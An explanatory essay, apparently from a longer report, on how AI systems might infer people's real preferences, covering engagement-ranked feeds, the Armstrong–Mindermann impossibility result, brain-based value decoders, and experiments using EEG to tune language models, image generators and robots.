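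People can show hypothetical bias without hiding what they want. A woman who says she would pay £5 for the labelled coffee may care about sustainability as much as her answer suggests, but have forgotten that she also has to pay for the rest of her shopping.

### When people choose what they do not want

Choices with real consequences can mislead too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. Her host might conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will move it. Kleinberg and his colleagues use a mathematical model to show how a social media company could make the same mistake even if it wanted only to make its users happy.

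The user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as her real ones. She views one post after another. After each post, there is a probability q that she still has something to gain from the next. Until she has had enough, a post is worth v to her on average. Each post also costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. Once she has had enough she would like to leave, but after each post there is a probability p that impulse carries her on to another. On average:

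Posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the posts she wanted to see and the second part the ones she did not. If she expects the benefit to be negative, she stays away altogether. With q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, the results are:

| Probability that impulse carries her on (p) | Posts viewed | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
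| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five in six) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If the company keeps making its posts harder to resist because visits are getting longer, she will eventually gain nothing from her visits, and one more step will make her quit. But visits can also get longer because the posts hold her interest for longer. With q at about 0.93 and p at zero, she would again view 15 posts but gain 7.5. The company could not distinguish these cases by the length of her visits. It would learn more by asking her, or by noticing that she had deleted her account.

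In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for such a gap on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users saw the two sets mixed together and said, for each post, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

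In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose the posts. But users wanted the algorithm's posts only slightly more than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political posts less (by 0.18). The posts it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24).

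Milli and colleagues then ranked the same posts, about 20 per user, by what each user had said they wanted. The top ten were less angry and less hostile than the algorithm's selection, almost entirely because they included fewer posts from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's selection. This suggests that users were not just giving respectable answers, since people who wanted to seem fair-minded would probably have rejected those attacks too. The experiment still cannot show that the answers reflected users' preferences better than their engagement did, because people may say they want fewer political arguments and still enjoy having them.

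Some kinds of behaviour match people's words better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of 715 American users with the values expressed in posts on X. The posts of the accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts were slightly negatively correlated with users' stated values (−0.15).

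Users' likes and reposts fitted their stated values, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against them. This may be because people often reply to posts that annoy them, though Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation with an experiment. Replies could strongly influence what users see, since X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on likes, reposts and replies comes from only 149 people.

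### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

Someone who keeps replying to infuriating posts may enjoy arguing, or may wish she could stop. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI cannot settle such questions from behaviour alone, however much of it the AI observes.

One model describes a person using two functions. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, a list of what the person would do in every situation. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An AI observes only the policy, p(R), and has to work out both p and R from it.

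For any planner p, there is a reversed planner, −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R) for every R. If the reversed planner is given the reversed reward, the two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A person who pursues a goal with ordinary competence behaves exactly like a person who has the opposite goal and gets everything backwards.

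Suppose a woman eats salad at home and crisps at parties, where the crisps are within reach. At least four accounts fit her behaviour perfectly:

| Account | What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Salad everywhere | Picks what she wants at home, and whatever is nearest at parties |
| Reversed | Crisps everywhere | Picks what she least wants at home, and whatever is nearest at parties |
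| No mistakes | Salad at home, crisps at parties | Always picks what she wants |
| No wants | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |

A host who believes the ordinary account will move the crisps away, while one who believes the guest makes no mistakes will refill the bowl. Watching the guest for longer would not help, because the proof assumes that the AI knows what she would do in every possible situation. Any reward function fits her behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Whatever the AI does for her, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under at least one of these reward functions.

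Choosing the simplest account of the data, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the reversed account, even though it is absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, the reversed account is about as simple as the ordinary one, because its program needs little more than two extra minus signs.

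The accounts with no mistakes or no wants are probably simpler still. A program that produces her planner and her reward function can also produce her behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. These two accounts add almost nothing to that shortest program, only "she wants whatever she does" or "she wants nothing". The ordinary account also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this takes a good deal of extra information. They also found that considering a program's running time did not solve the problem.

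An AI therefore needs some assumption about people that it cannot get from observation alone. RLHF already relies on one, because the Bradley–Terry model treats a rater's errors as random, so that people pick the answer they prefer more often than not. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that every such method has to assume some model of human preferences, whether or not its designers say so. Assuming random errors works badly when people make the same mistake every time. If the woman overeats at every party, an AI that assumed random errors would conclude that she wants to overeat. The research on wilful ignorance also had to assume that players who pay not to see a stranger's payoffs want to remain ignorant.

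People often agree about one another's motives, which Armstrong and Mindermann explain by the assumptions people share. An AI could learn much about those assumptions from text, where people constantly say which of their actions they regret. The woman might write to a friend the next morning that she wishes she had left the crisps alone. Her message is behaviour too, and a perverse enough planner could make her write the opposite of what she wants, so the AI would still have to assume that she meant it. That assumption is much more reasonable than assuming she makes no mistakes, and it gives the AI a reason to use her words to interpret her choices.

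### Would it help to know the brain's algorithm?

The proof concerns what people do, so it leaves open whether looking inside the brain would help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing so confidently that he seems to have an even better one. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win.

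Alice could use a different algorithm for each motive. If she wants the money, she might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%. If she wants Bob to win, she might estimate her chance from his behaviour and call if it is below 50%. Both algorithms lead her to call, but someone who could see which one she was using in her head could tell her motive.

The algorithm behind a person's choices reveals her motives only if the reader knows what each part of it represents. *Learning human preferences*, a forum post, distinguishes black-box knowledge of an agent (how it responds to any input) from white-box knowledge (how it works internally). If Alice's algorithm is written as computer code, a programmer can tell from the variable names which one is her chance of winning. Brain activity has no such names, and a researcher who confused her chance of winning with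 Bob's would get her motive backwards. There may not even be a separate part of the brain that corresponds to a preference, since "preference" could be a way of describing how the whole person behaves.

Knowing the brain's algorithm could therefore rule out explanations that behaviour cannot, but only with further assumptions about what the algorithm's parts mean. Researchers can give brain activity a meaning by training a neural decoder to match it to people's choices or ratings, but the decoder then picks up any mistakes in those choices. A decoder trained on what the woman eats at parties would learn to treat the brain activity before she eats a handful of crisps as a sign that she wants them.

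## Can brain recordings reveal preferences a person has not stated?

Whether a neural decoder can avoid copying people's mistakes depends largely on how researchers build and test it. Researchers can already predict choices from brain activity somewhat better than chance, though usually less accurately than they could with cheaper evidence. It is much harder to show that a decoder is right when it contradicts what a person sincerely says they want.

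### How to build a decoder of value

Most researchers who look for value in the brain use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active neurons use oxygen, and a few seconds later fresh blood brings more, which changes the signal the scanner picks up. According to the review *Beyond Self-Report*, fMRI typically locates activity to within 2–3 millimetres and times it to within about 2–5 seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, often hundreds of times a second. EEG is cheaper and faster than fMRI, but the skull blurs the signal, which comes mostly from the brain's surface.

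The two brain regions that matter most for value are the ventral striatum, which lies deep in the brain and includes the nucleus accumbens, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) cites reviews covering more than 200 datasets, in which activity in both regions correlated with estimates from every method economists use to measure how much people value things, from snacks to charities.

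Those reviews show that activity tends to rise with value. To work backwards from activity to value, researchers build a decoder in five steps:

1. They record a person's brain while she looks at, say, 20 products, several times each.
2. They reduce the recording to a few numbers for each product, called features, such as the average activity in the striatum.
3. They collect labels, which are whatever the decoder should predict, such as her ratings or choices.
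4. They fit a statistical model that turns the features into the labels as accurately as possible.
5. They test the model on products or people that it did not see while they were fitting it.

The last step is essential because a scan contains so many signals. Levy and colleagues, whose data Webb's team analysed, recorded about 250,000 signals, while each person made only a few hundred choices. Some signals will match the choices by chance, and a model that relies on those signals will fail on new products. Researchers reduce this risk by picking brain regions in advance or by penalising models that use many signals.

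### Predicting choices from a scan

In 2011 Levy and colleagues scanned 12 people while they looked at 20 goods, including music CDs and lottery tickets. The participants did not know they would later choose between the goods. After leaving the scanner, they chose twice between the goods in every possible pair. The researchers ranked each person's goods by how strongly the medial prefrontal cortex had responded, and predicted that the person would pick the higher-ranked good in each pair. These predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions based on the striatum were about as accurate, while those based on a visual region at the back of the brain were no better than chance.

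Accuracy reached 83% for the goods furthest apart in the ranking. But each person had only one pair that far apart, so this figure comes from 24 choices.

Webb and colleagues reanalysed the data with a model that also used the size of the difference in activity between two products. They compared this model with one that used each product's price and average Amazon star rating.

| Evidence used to predict a choice between two goods | Correct predictions |
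|---|---|
| Ranking of brain responses | 56% |
| Size of the difference in brain responses | 58–60% |
| Price and Amazon stars | about 65% |
| Price, Amazon stars and brain responses | 70–71% |
| The same person's other choice between the same goods | 91% |

Prices and stars reflect public tastes, so the five or six points that brain responses added suggest that the scans picked up something about each person's own tastes. The models in the middle three rows were fitted to the same choices they predicted, but Webb and colleagues say the results held when they kept half the data aside. Part of the gain from using the size of the differences came from three people for whom a stronger response counted in the model as liking a product less. The study also did not compare the scans with participants' own ratings of the goods, the obvious alternative for an AI that can ask questions.

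Webb and colleagues attributed over 95% of the variance in their model to measurement error, though they treat this estimate as an upper limit. This noise made the model underestimate even an obvious preference. Each lottery ticket offered an even chance of a prize, and participants always preferred a larger prize to the $10 one. Yet even after a partial correction for noise, the model predicted that the larger prizes would raise demand by only about 10% with data from the prefrontal cortex and 20% with data from the striatum.

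Other studies have done a little better. Smith and colleagues (2014) used a similar design with foods and a method that selected useful signals from across the brain. They correctly predicted about 61% of the choices held back from the model. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy. One of the two brain regions most useful for these predictions handles vision, so the decoder may have responded partly to what the packages looked like.

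In a 2010 experiment, Tusche and colleagues used brain recordings to predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether people would say they were willing to buy a car they had seen in the scanner. The recordings were predictive even for people who had been concentrating on another task. This is among the better evidence that people's brains evaluate things even when the people aren't asked to. But the decoder predicted what people said afterwards, so the experimenters could have learned the same thing by asking.

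### Using a weak decoder to reward honesty

A decoder can be useful even when it is often wrong, if people have a reason to hide what they want. Suppose the residents of a building are deciding whether to hire a security guard, and each will pay according to how much they say the guard is worth to them. Each resident can save money by pretending not to care. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and have proved that no set of rules based on people's reports alone can solve it completely.

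Suppose a resident can save $1 by lying, but must pay a fine whenever her report disagrees with a brain decoder that is right 60% of the time. The decoder will contradict a lie 60% of the time and the truth 40% of the time. Lying raises her chance of a fine by 20 percentage points, so any fine above $5 would cost her more on average than the lie saves. If the decoder were right only 52% of the time, the fine would have to exceed $25.

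*Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment with ten people in a brain scanner. In each of 50 rounds, a screen told participants how much an imaginary public good was worth to them, either $0–2 or $8–10. They then reported a low or high value, and paid more tax if their report conflicted with the value decoded from their brain activity. Participants told the truth almost every time. The group achieved 93% of the highest possible benefit, compared with 23% under the best rules that did not use brain data.

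The decoder itself was right only 56% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%. The system worked because the researchers had told participants to expect 60%, the rate in an earlier experiment, and the participants' average guess was 64%. Psychologists had found a similar effect in "bogus pipeline" experiments, which began in 1971 and used a fake machine. People who believed the machine could detect their real attitudes tended to admit to more unflattering ones.

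The experimenters also assigned the values, so the decoder only had to detect whether someone had just seen a small or a large number, which is very different from detecting what they want. The experiment is still relevant to concealed preferences, because it shows that the threat of measurement can make what people say more truthful. It doesn't help with disowned preferences, because a man who sincerely denies caring about status would keep denying it even after paying the fine.

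### Forecasting what a crowd will like

Neuroforecasting uses the brain activity of a few dozen people to predict what a much larger group will choose. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* describes an early success, in which activity in people's value regions while they listened to songs correlated with the songs' popularity over the next three years. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in both the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted each person's own decisions, but only activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted which projects would be funded weeks later.

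In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) looked for an explanation using scans from two earlier experiments, one with 36 crowdfunding projects and one with 32 online videos. They also asked 2,956 new people online about the projects and 992 about the videos. The table shows how much of the variation in popularity among the online participants each kind of evidence explained.

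| Online group | Scanned people's choices | Their brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects, everyone | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Projects, the quarter most like the scanned people | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Projects, the quarter least like them | 8% | 23% | 27% |
| Videos, everyone | less than 1% | 22% | 23% |

The scanned people's choices of projects were a better guide to people of similar age, education and background. Their brain activity was about equally informative for everyone. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that the value of an option to someone has two parts:

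Value to a person = value shared by most people + value particular to that person

On their account, the nucleus accumbens registers an early emotional reaction that people largely share, and the medial prefrontal cortex then adds personal considerations. The scanned people's responses to the same projects support this, since they were more alike in the nucleus accumbens than in the prefrontal cortex.

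The percentages need some caution because, with so few projects, two measures of brain activity unrelated to popularity would still explain about 6% of the variation by luck. The online participants' preferences also correlated only weakly with outcomes on the real websites (0.12 for the projects and 0.24 for the videos). But the same region gave the best forecast in both experiments, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

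If the explanation is right, the brain signal that best forecasts a crowd's choices gives the least information about how its members differ. That makes it more useful for advertising than for value learning, since text is already a good source of information about what people have in common. To show that scans add to text, researchers would need to compare their forecasts with those of a language model that had read the project descriptions.

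In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, Yun, Heaton and colleagues (2026) did include a measure based on text, the emotional tone of transcripts of business pitches. They recorded EEG from 28 people watching 14 pitches from the television show *Shark Tank*, and asked 497 others online how interested they would be in investing. The EEG measure compared alpha waves (rhythms of 8–13 cycles per second) on the left and right sides of the forehead. Differences between the two sides in the first ten seconds of a pitch predicted the online group's interest and how much money the entrepreneurs raised, beyond what the viewers' ratings and the transcripts' emotional tone predicted.

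Emotional tone is a crude summary of a pitch, so this was an easy test for the EEG. The study was also very small. Yun and colleagues calculated that it had at most a 38% chance of detecting even a large link between pitch outcomes and another of their measures, how similarly the viewers' brains responded. They call the work exploratory.

### What does activity in a region mean?

In 2000, Phelps and colleagues reported an apparent brain signal of unstated attitudes. They scanned 14 White Americans looking at photographs of unfamiliar Black and White men. The amygdala, a region often associated with fear, tended to respond more strongly to the Black faces in people with more pro-White IAT scores. This response was unrelated to their answers to a questionnaire about racism. In a second experiment, which used photographs of famous and well-liked Black and White men, the response was no longer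 related to IAT scores.

Later studies made the finding harder to interpret. In 2003 Phelps and other colleagues tested a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, and she had an ordinary pro-White score on the race IAT. The amygdala therefore isn't necessary for whatever the test measures. In 2005 Lieberman and colleagues found that Black participants also responded more strongly to Black faces, which suggests that some of the response comes from associations learned from the surrounding culture. Wheeler and Fiske reported the same year that the response appeared when people sorted the faces into social categories but not when they judged whether each person would like a particular vegetable.

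Other results fit better with a quick, hidden reaction that people then restrain. Cunningham and colleagues (2004) showed faces for either 30 milliseconds or about half a second. The amygdala's extra response to Black faces was larger when the faces appeared for 30 milliseconds, and frontal regions involved in self-control were more active when they appeared for longer. But a 2014 review by Chekroud and colleagues concluded that associations with danger learned from the surrounding culture explain the amygdala findings better than prejudice does.

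Inferring a state of mind from activity in a brain region, called reverse inference, is risky because most regions do many things. In 2011 a marketing consultant wrote in the *New York Times* that people love their iPhones. The evidence was that the sound and sight of a ringing phone had activated the insula, which the consultant associated with love and compassion. More than 40 neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies.

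In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack showed how to calculate the strength of such an inference. In a database of past experiments, Broca's area, often thought of as the brain's language region, was active in about 19% of comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that did not. Someone who initially thinks there is an even chance that a task involves language should raise that estimate to about 70% (19 out of 27) after seeing activity in Broca's area, which makes the activity useful evidence but far from proof.

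Activity in the regions that track value is also ambiguous. The medial prefrontal cortex becomes more active both when people like something and when they are confident in their judgement, so a strong response may reflect either liking or confidence. A decoder that predicts held-out data accurately provides better evidence than a guess based on what a region is known for, but its accuracy shows only that it can predict the kind of label it was trained on.

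### How consistent are brain measures?

Phelps and colleagues compared people with one another, which requires a highly reliable measure. In a sample of 14, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.86, so the true correlation could be very strong or almost absent.

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Elliott and colleagues combined 90 experiments that had scanned the same people twice while they did a task. Measurements of activity in a brain region had an average test-retest reliability of about 0.40, lower than the 0.50 usually found for the IAT. At that reliability, someone in the upper half of the group on the first scan would have about a 63% chance of being there again on the second. The team also analysed two newer datasets, in which reliability ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. As with the IAT, a task can produce the same average response every time and still rank people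 inconsistently.

Kragel and colleagues replied in 2021 that fMRI can be very reliable if researchers use the right measure. Elliott's team had mostly examined average activity in single regions, whereas decoders combine many signals, which lets some of the noise cancel out. Kragel and colleagues gave examples of these combined patterns with good or excellent reliability, at least over short periods. Their reply is fair, and it favours decoders over older studies of single regions. But a pattern can be reliable without measuring what someone wants, just as a person's height can be measured reliably without revealing their preferences.

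Small samples are a separate problem. Marek and colleagues (2022) used scans from about 50,000 people to look for links between the brain and traits such as cognitive ability and mental health. Most correlations were close to zero, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. With 25 people, a typical sample in the field, an estimated correlation could be off by about 0.5 in either direction. They concluded that finding such links reliably requires thousands of people.

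Spisak and colleagues answered in 2023 that results from models using whole patterns of activity can replicate with 75 to 500 people. Marek's team responded that this applies mainly to the strongest links. A 2025 study by Ooi and colleagues found that longer scans can partly make up for fewer people, and that about 30 minutes per person usually gives the best value for money. Brain measures of differences between people are improving, but they are still expensive and the effects are still small.

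These criticisms apply less to a decoder built for one person. Levy and colleagues asked which of two goods a person preferred, so it did not matter whether her brain responded more strongly than other people's. An assistant that serves one user could in principle learn her patterns well by scanning her for many hours. Comparisons between people matter again if the question is whether a man cares about status more than he admits or more than most people do, because answering it requires a scale that applies to other people too.

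### Can a decoder learn from biased reports?

Even a scanner with no noise would leave a problem of calibration, which means tying the signal to the quantity someone wants to measure. Suppose researchers train a decoder on people's reports. Let x be the brain recording, v how much a person really values an option, and b the bias in the report, so that the report is:

y = v + b

With enough data, a decoder fitted to minimise its squared error will give the average report that goes with each recording. Writing E[y | x] for the average of y among cases with recording x:

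Decoder's output = E[y | x] = E[v | x] + E[b | x]

The first part is what the researchers want, and the second is the bias. If the bias is unrelated to the recording, the second part is a constant and does little harm. For example, if a polite woman rates everything one point too high, her decoder will too, but it will still rank her options correctly.

Self-deception is more troublesome because the bias depends on what the person is looking at. Suppose the man who denies caring about status actually values a job for both the interest of the work and the grandness of its title, while his reports count only the work:

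| Job | Interest of the work | Grandness of the title | Real value to him (v) | His report (y) | Bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Vice-president | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | −5 |

Suppose his brain contains two clean signals, one for the work and one for the title, and the scanner records both perfectly. A decoder trained on his reports about many jobs will give no weight to the title signal, because the title never affects what he says. It will then rank the researcher's job higher, as he does in his reports, even though he really prefers to be vice-president and the recording contains the signal for that preference.

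Testing the decoder on held-out reports would not expose the mistake, because those reports have the same bias. The decoder would get a perfect score for repeating what he says. High accuracy on this kind of test is much of the evidence for value decoders, but it cannot by itself show that a decoder has found anything a person leaves out.

Researchers could train the decoder on his choices instead. If he keeps taking lower salaries for grander titles, the decoder will learn to use the second signal. But a much cheaper model trained only on his choices would also learn that he prefers grand titles.

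A more promising approach is to train the decoder where people are candid and apply it where they are not. Most people have no reason to mislead anyone about snacks, so their reports about snacks have little bias. If the brain represents the value of a snack and the value of a job title in the same way, a decoder trained on snacks could reveal how much the title matters. This requires a transfer assumption, which is that a given recording indicates the same value in both situations:

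E[v | x, candid] = E[v | x, guarded]

Some evidence supports part of this assumption. Gross and colleagues reported in 2014 that a decoder trained on people's responses to snacks could predict their preferences among activities such as sport or going out for drinks, and vice versa. This fits the idea that the brain uses a common scale of value. But people are fairly candid about both snacks and sport, so the experiment did not test whether a decoder still works when someone is hiding a preference.

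A decoder trained on relaxed people might fail on guarded ones because being guarded changes the recording. Suppose activity in some brain region equals the value of an option when people are relaxed, and embarrassment adds two units. An option worth 3 to an embarrassed person will then appear to be worth 5. The decoder could not have learned to correct for this, since nobody was embarrassed during training. A man who finds questions about status uncomfortable could therefore appear to crave status.

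People may also interfere with a brain recording on purpose. In 2011 Ganis and colleagues used fMRI to identify which participants were concealing that they recognised a date. They were right every time, but accuracy fell to 33% when participants secretly made tiny movements of their fingers and toes. An employee who wanted to hide a plan to leave could learn to do this in a few minutes.

Another way to avoid relying on biased reports is to start from a theory of what a brain signal represents. Activity in the ventral striatum seems to reflect reward prediction errors, the difference between how good an outcome is and how good the person expected it to be. Bucher, Yan and colleagues, in *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, propose using this to infer people's preferences and beliefs. For example, if a man thinks he is equally likely to get either of two jobs,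 news that he got the one he prefers should produce the larger response. Researchers don't have to train a decoder on what he says, but the theory has to be correct for jobs as well as for money and juice. They also have to know what he expected, because fairly good news that surprises him can produce a larger response than better news he expected.

Researchers could test the transfer assumption for concealed preferences by adapting the experiment of Krajbich and colleagues, who knew v exactly because they assigned the values. Researchers could train a decoder on rounds in which participants have no reason to lie, then pay participants to hide their values and see whether the decoder still reads those values correctly. They cannot assign a disowned preference, so they would have to test for one against a later outcome, such as whether people take a grander title over a higher salary. A decoder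 trained on snacks would have to predict that outcome better than those people's own forecasts, past choices and messages do.

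## What happens when brain signals are used to train AI systems?

Researchers have connected neural decoders to language models, image generators and robots, so that a person's brain activity changes what the AI does. Most of these systems use EEG. The recordings usually carry some information about what people think of the AI's work, but in nearly every case people could have given the same information by pressing a button, and often they did.

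### Tuning a language model on readers' EEG

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, describe what they believe is the first attempt to tune a language model on preferences inferred from EEG. They used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The readers' task was to work out whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. Harada and Oseki then took four steps:

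1. They arranged the sentences in pairs and counted a positive sentence as better than a neutral or negative one. These labels came from a standard collection of review sentences, not from the readers.
2. They trained a decoder, built on the language model Llama 3 8B, to give the better sentence in each pair a higher score. The decoder received both the text and the EEG recorded as people read each word.
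3. They ran the decoder on sentences it had not seen in training, which produced 3,640 pairs with an inferred preference.
4. They used direct preference optimization on these pairs to make GPT-2 Large, a small and old language model, write more positive reviews.

The table shows how often two versions of the decoder picked the better sentence.

| Decoder's input | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
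|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4% | 77.4% |

EEG added two to four percentage points. Random numbers made the decoder worse, so the gain did not come just from having more inputs. A stricter control would have used real EEG from a different sentence, which resembles the right recording but contains no information about the target sentence.

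People had rated only 47 of the sentences on a five-point scale, so Harada and Oseki compared EEG with explicit labels on the 506 pairs they could make from those sentences. GPT-4o judged which of the tuned models wrote more positive reviews. The model tuned with EEG did about as well as the one tuned on human ratings, or slightly better. When tuned on all the available pairs, it tended to write positive text even after a negative opening. For example, it continued with "Absolutely!" when given the start of a scathing review that asked whether we really need a 77-minute film to tell us something.

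The readers could easily have typed everything that the EEG supplied. A reader who enjoys savage reviews would still have counted as preferring the kind ones, so theEEG labels did not reflect readers' own preferences. Harada and Oseki used GPT-4o, which saw only text, to judge how positive the results were, so a text model could probably have supplied the original labels too. Their method might save effort because people would only have to read, but someone must first provide labels to train the decoder.

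### Redrawing a picture until the viewer is satisfied

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used people's own opinions. Ten healthy volunteers each looked at 130 AI-generated pictures made from written prompts and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted their answers correctly 81% of the time, using EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the press. Electrodes over the brain's movement areas contributed little, so the decoder was probably not just detecting finger movement.

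Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder in a feedback loop. Whenever it indicated that the viewer was dissatisfied, another AI model criticised the picture, rewrote the prompt and tried again. With GPT-4o's image generator, people were satisfied with 65% of the first pictures and 92% of the final ones. With Stable Diffusion XL, a weaker generator, the figure rose from 3% to 28%.

These gains do not show that the EEG was needed, because Zhang and colleagues compared the results with the first picture, not with a system that revised every picture without EEG or one that let people press a button. Suppose each new picture has a 65% chance of satisfying a user, and the decoder is right 80% of the time whether or not she is satisfied. Out of 100 pictures, it accepts 52 that she likes (80% of 65) and 7 that she doesn't (20% of 35), so she likes 88% of the pictures it accepts (52 out of 59).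 If she used a button instead, she would get a picture she liked within five tries more than 99% of the time.

The mistakes in their examples were also easy to put into words. One prompt asked for seven ice cubes and three coins, and the first picture did not match. Participants rated every picture twice, and the researchers discarded trials where the two ratings differed. People may well have found their preferences hardest to express in those trials, so the experiment provides little evidence about preferences that people can't put into words.

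Zhang and colleagues intend the system for people who cannot easily speak or type, such as those with motor neurone disease. A replacement for the button would be very valuable to them, even if less accurate. But these people know what they want and could put it into words if they had a way to communicate.

### The brain's response to a mistake

An error-related potential is a brief change in the EEG when a person notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), the average signal on trials with errors dipped at about 200 milliseconds and peaked near 300. Participants pressed a button only on those trials, so the movement may have produced part of the signal.

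In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. If a person watches the agent, a program can lower the reward for an action whenever it detects an error-related potential in the person's brain signals. Donoso cites robot experiments from as early as 2010 that used reward and error signals, and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) used EEG to speed up an agent's learning. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach for self-driving cars, because having people rank a system's outputs by hand is "time-consuming and indirect".

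A person watching a robot could press a key marked "wrong" instead of having their EEG recorded. EEG may be faster and less tiring, which matters if an agent needs thousands of corrections, but it provides the same information. Donoso also argues that brain signals are more objective than ratings because some valuation happens automatically. An automatic response is probably harder to fake, but a decoder trained on people's ratings can still learn the biases in those ratings.

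*Neural Value Alignment*, which Xin Xu, Sang Wan Lee and colleagues published in August 2026, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A robot that brings a thirsty woman a towel has misunderstood her goal, while one that brings her water in a vase has understood the goal but chosen a strange method. According to KAIST, the South Korean university that led the work, the EEG of people watching an AI perform tasks differed between the two kinds of mistake. The researchers trained a decoder to tell the two kinds apart. They also designed an algorithm that reconsiders the goal after the first kind and changes only the method after the second.

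In simulations, an agent that used both signals adapted to a sudden change of goal faster than agents that used only one of them or relied on the person's behaviour. *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026), published in New Atlas, presented the system as a way for an AI to detect that it has misunderstood someone. KAIST calls the brain's response unconscious, but the woman with the towel knows that she wanted a drink and could say so. KAIST does not report a comparison with an agent that is corrected in words.

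The brain's error signals may be especially misleading about preferences a person denies having, because these signals depend on what the person expects. Suppose a man says he doesn't care about status, but an AI correctly guesses that he would prefer the job with the grander title and recommends it. He expected a recommendation based on what he had said, so his brain might well respond as if the AI had made a mistake.

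False alarms are another problem, as *When a brain interface should undo a command* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) explains in describing work by Paul Weger and colleagues. Ten people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons, played a racing game by making grasping movements. The researchers trained a detector to recognise unwanted lane changes and reverse them, and two of the ten played with it running live. If 5 commands in 100 are wrong, a detector that catches 80% of them will fix 4. If it also reverses 10% of the correct commands, it will spoil 9 or 10. The brain signal could arrive sooner than any typed correction, but the players knew which lane they wanted, so it wasn't revealing a hidden preference.

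Moral opinions may be harder to detect from brain signals than reactions to mistakes. Researchers who recorded people's EEG as they read could detect reactions to factual errors with about 66% accuracy but could not distinguish moral agreement from disagreement.

### When text already predicts the response

Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Concept2Brain*, trained a model to work in the opposite direction, predicting the EEG that a picture or phrase would produce. They used recordings of 88 people looking at 360 photographs. Dolan (2026) explains in *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves* that one network learned to compress each recording into 256 numbers, along with a label for the person. CLIP, an existing model from OpenAI, represents both pictures and words as lists of 512 numbers. A second network learned to translate CLIP's 512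 numbers into the 256 numbers that the first network can expand into simulated EEG for any of the 88 people.

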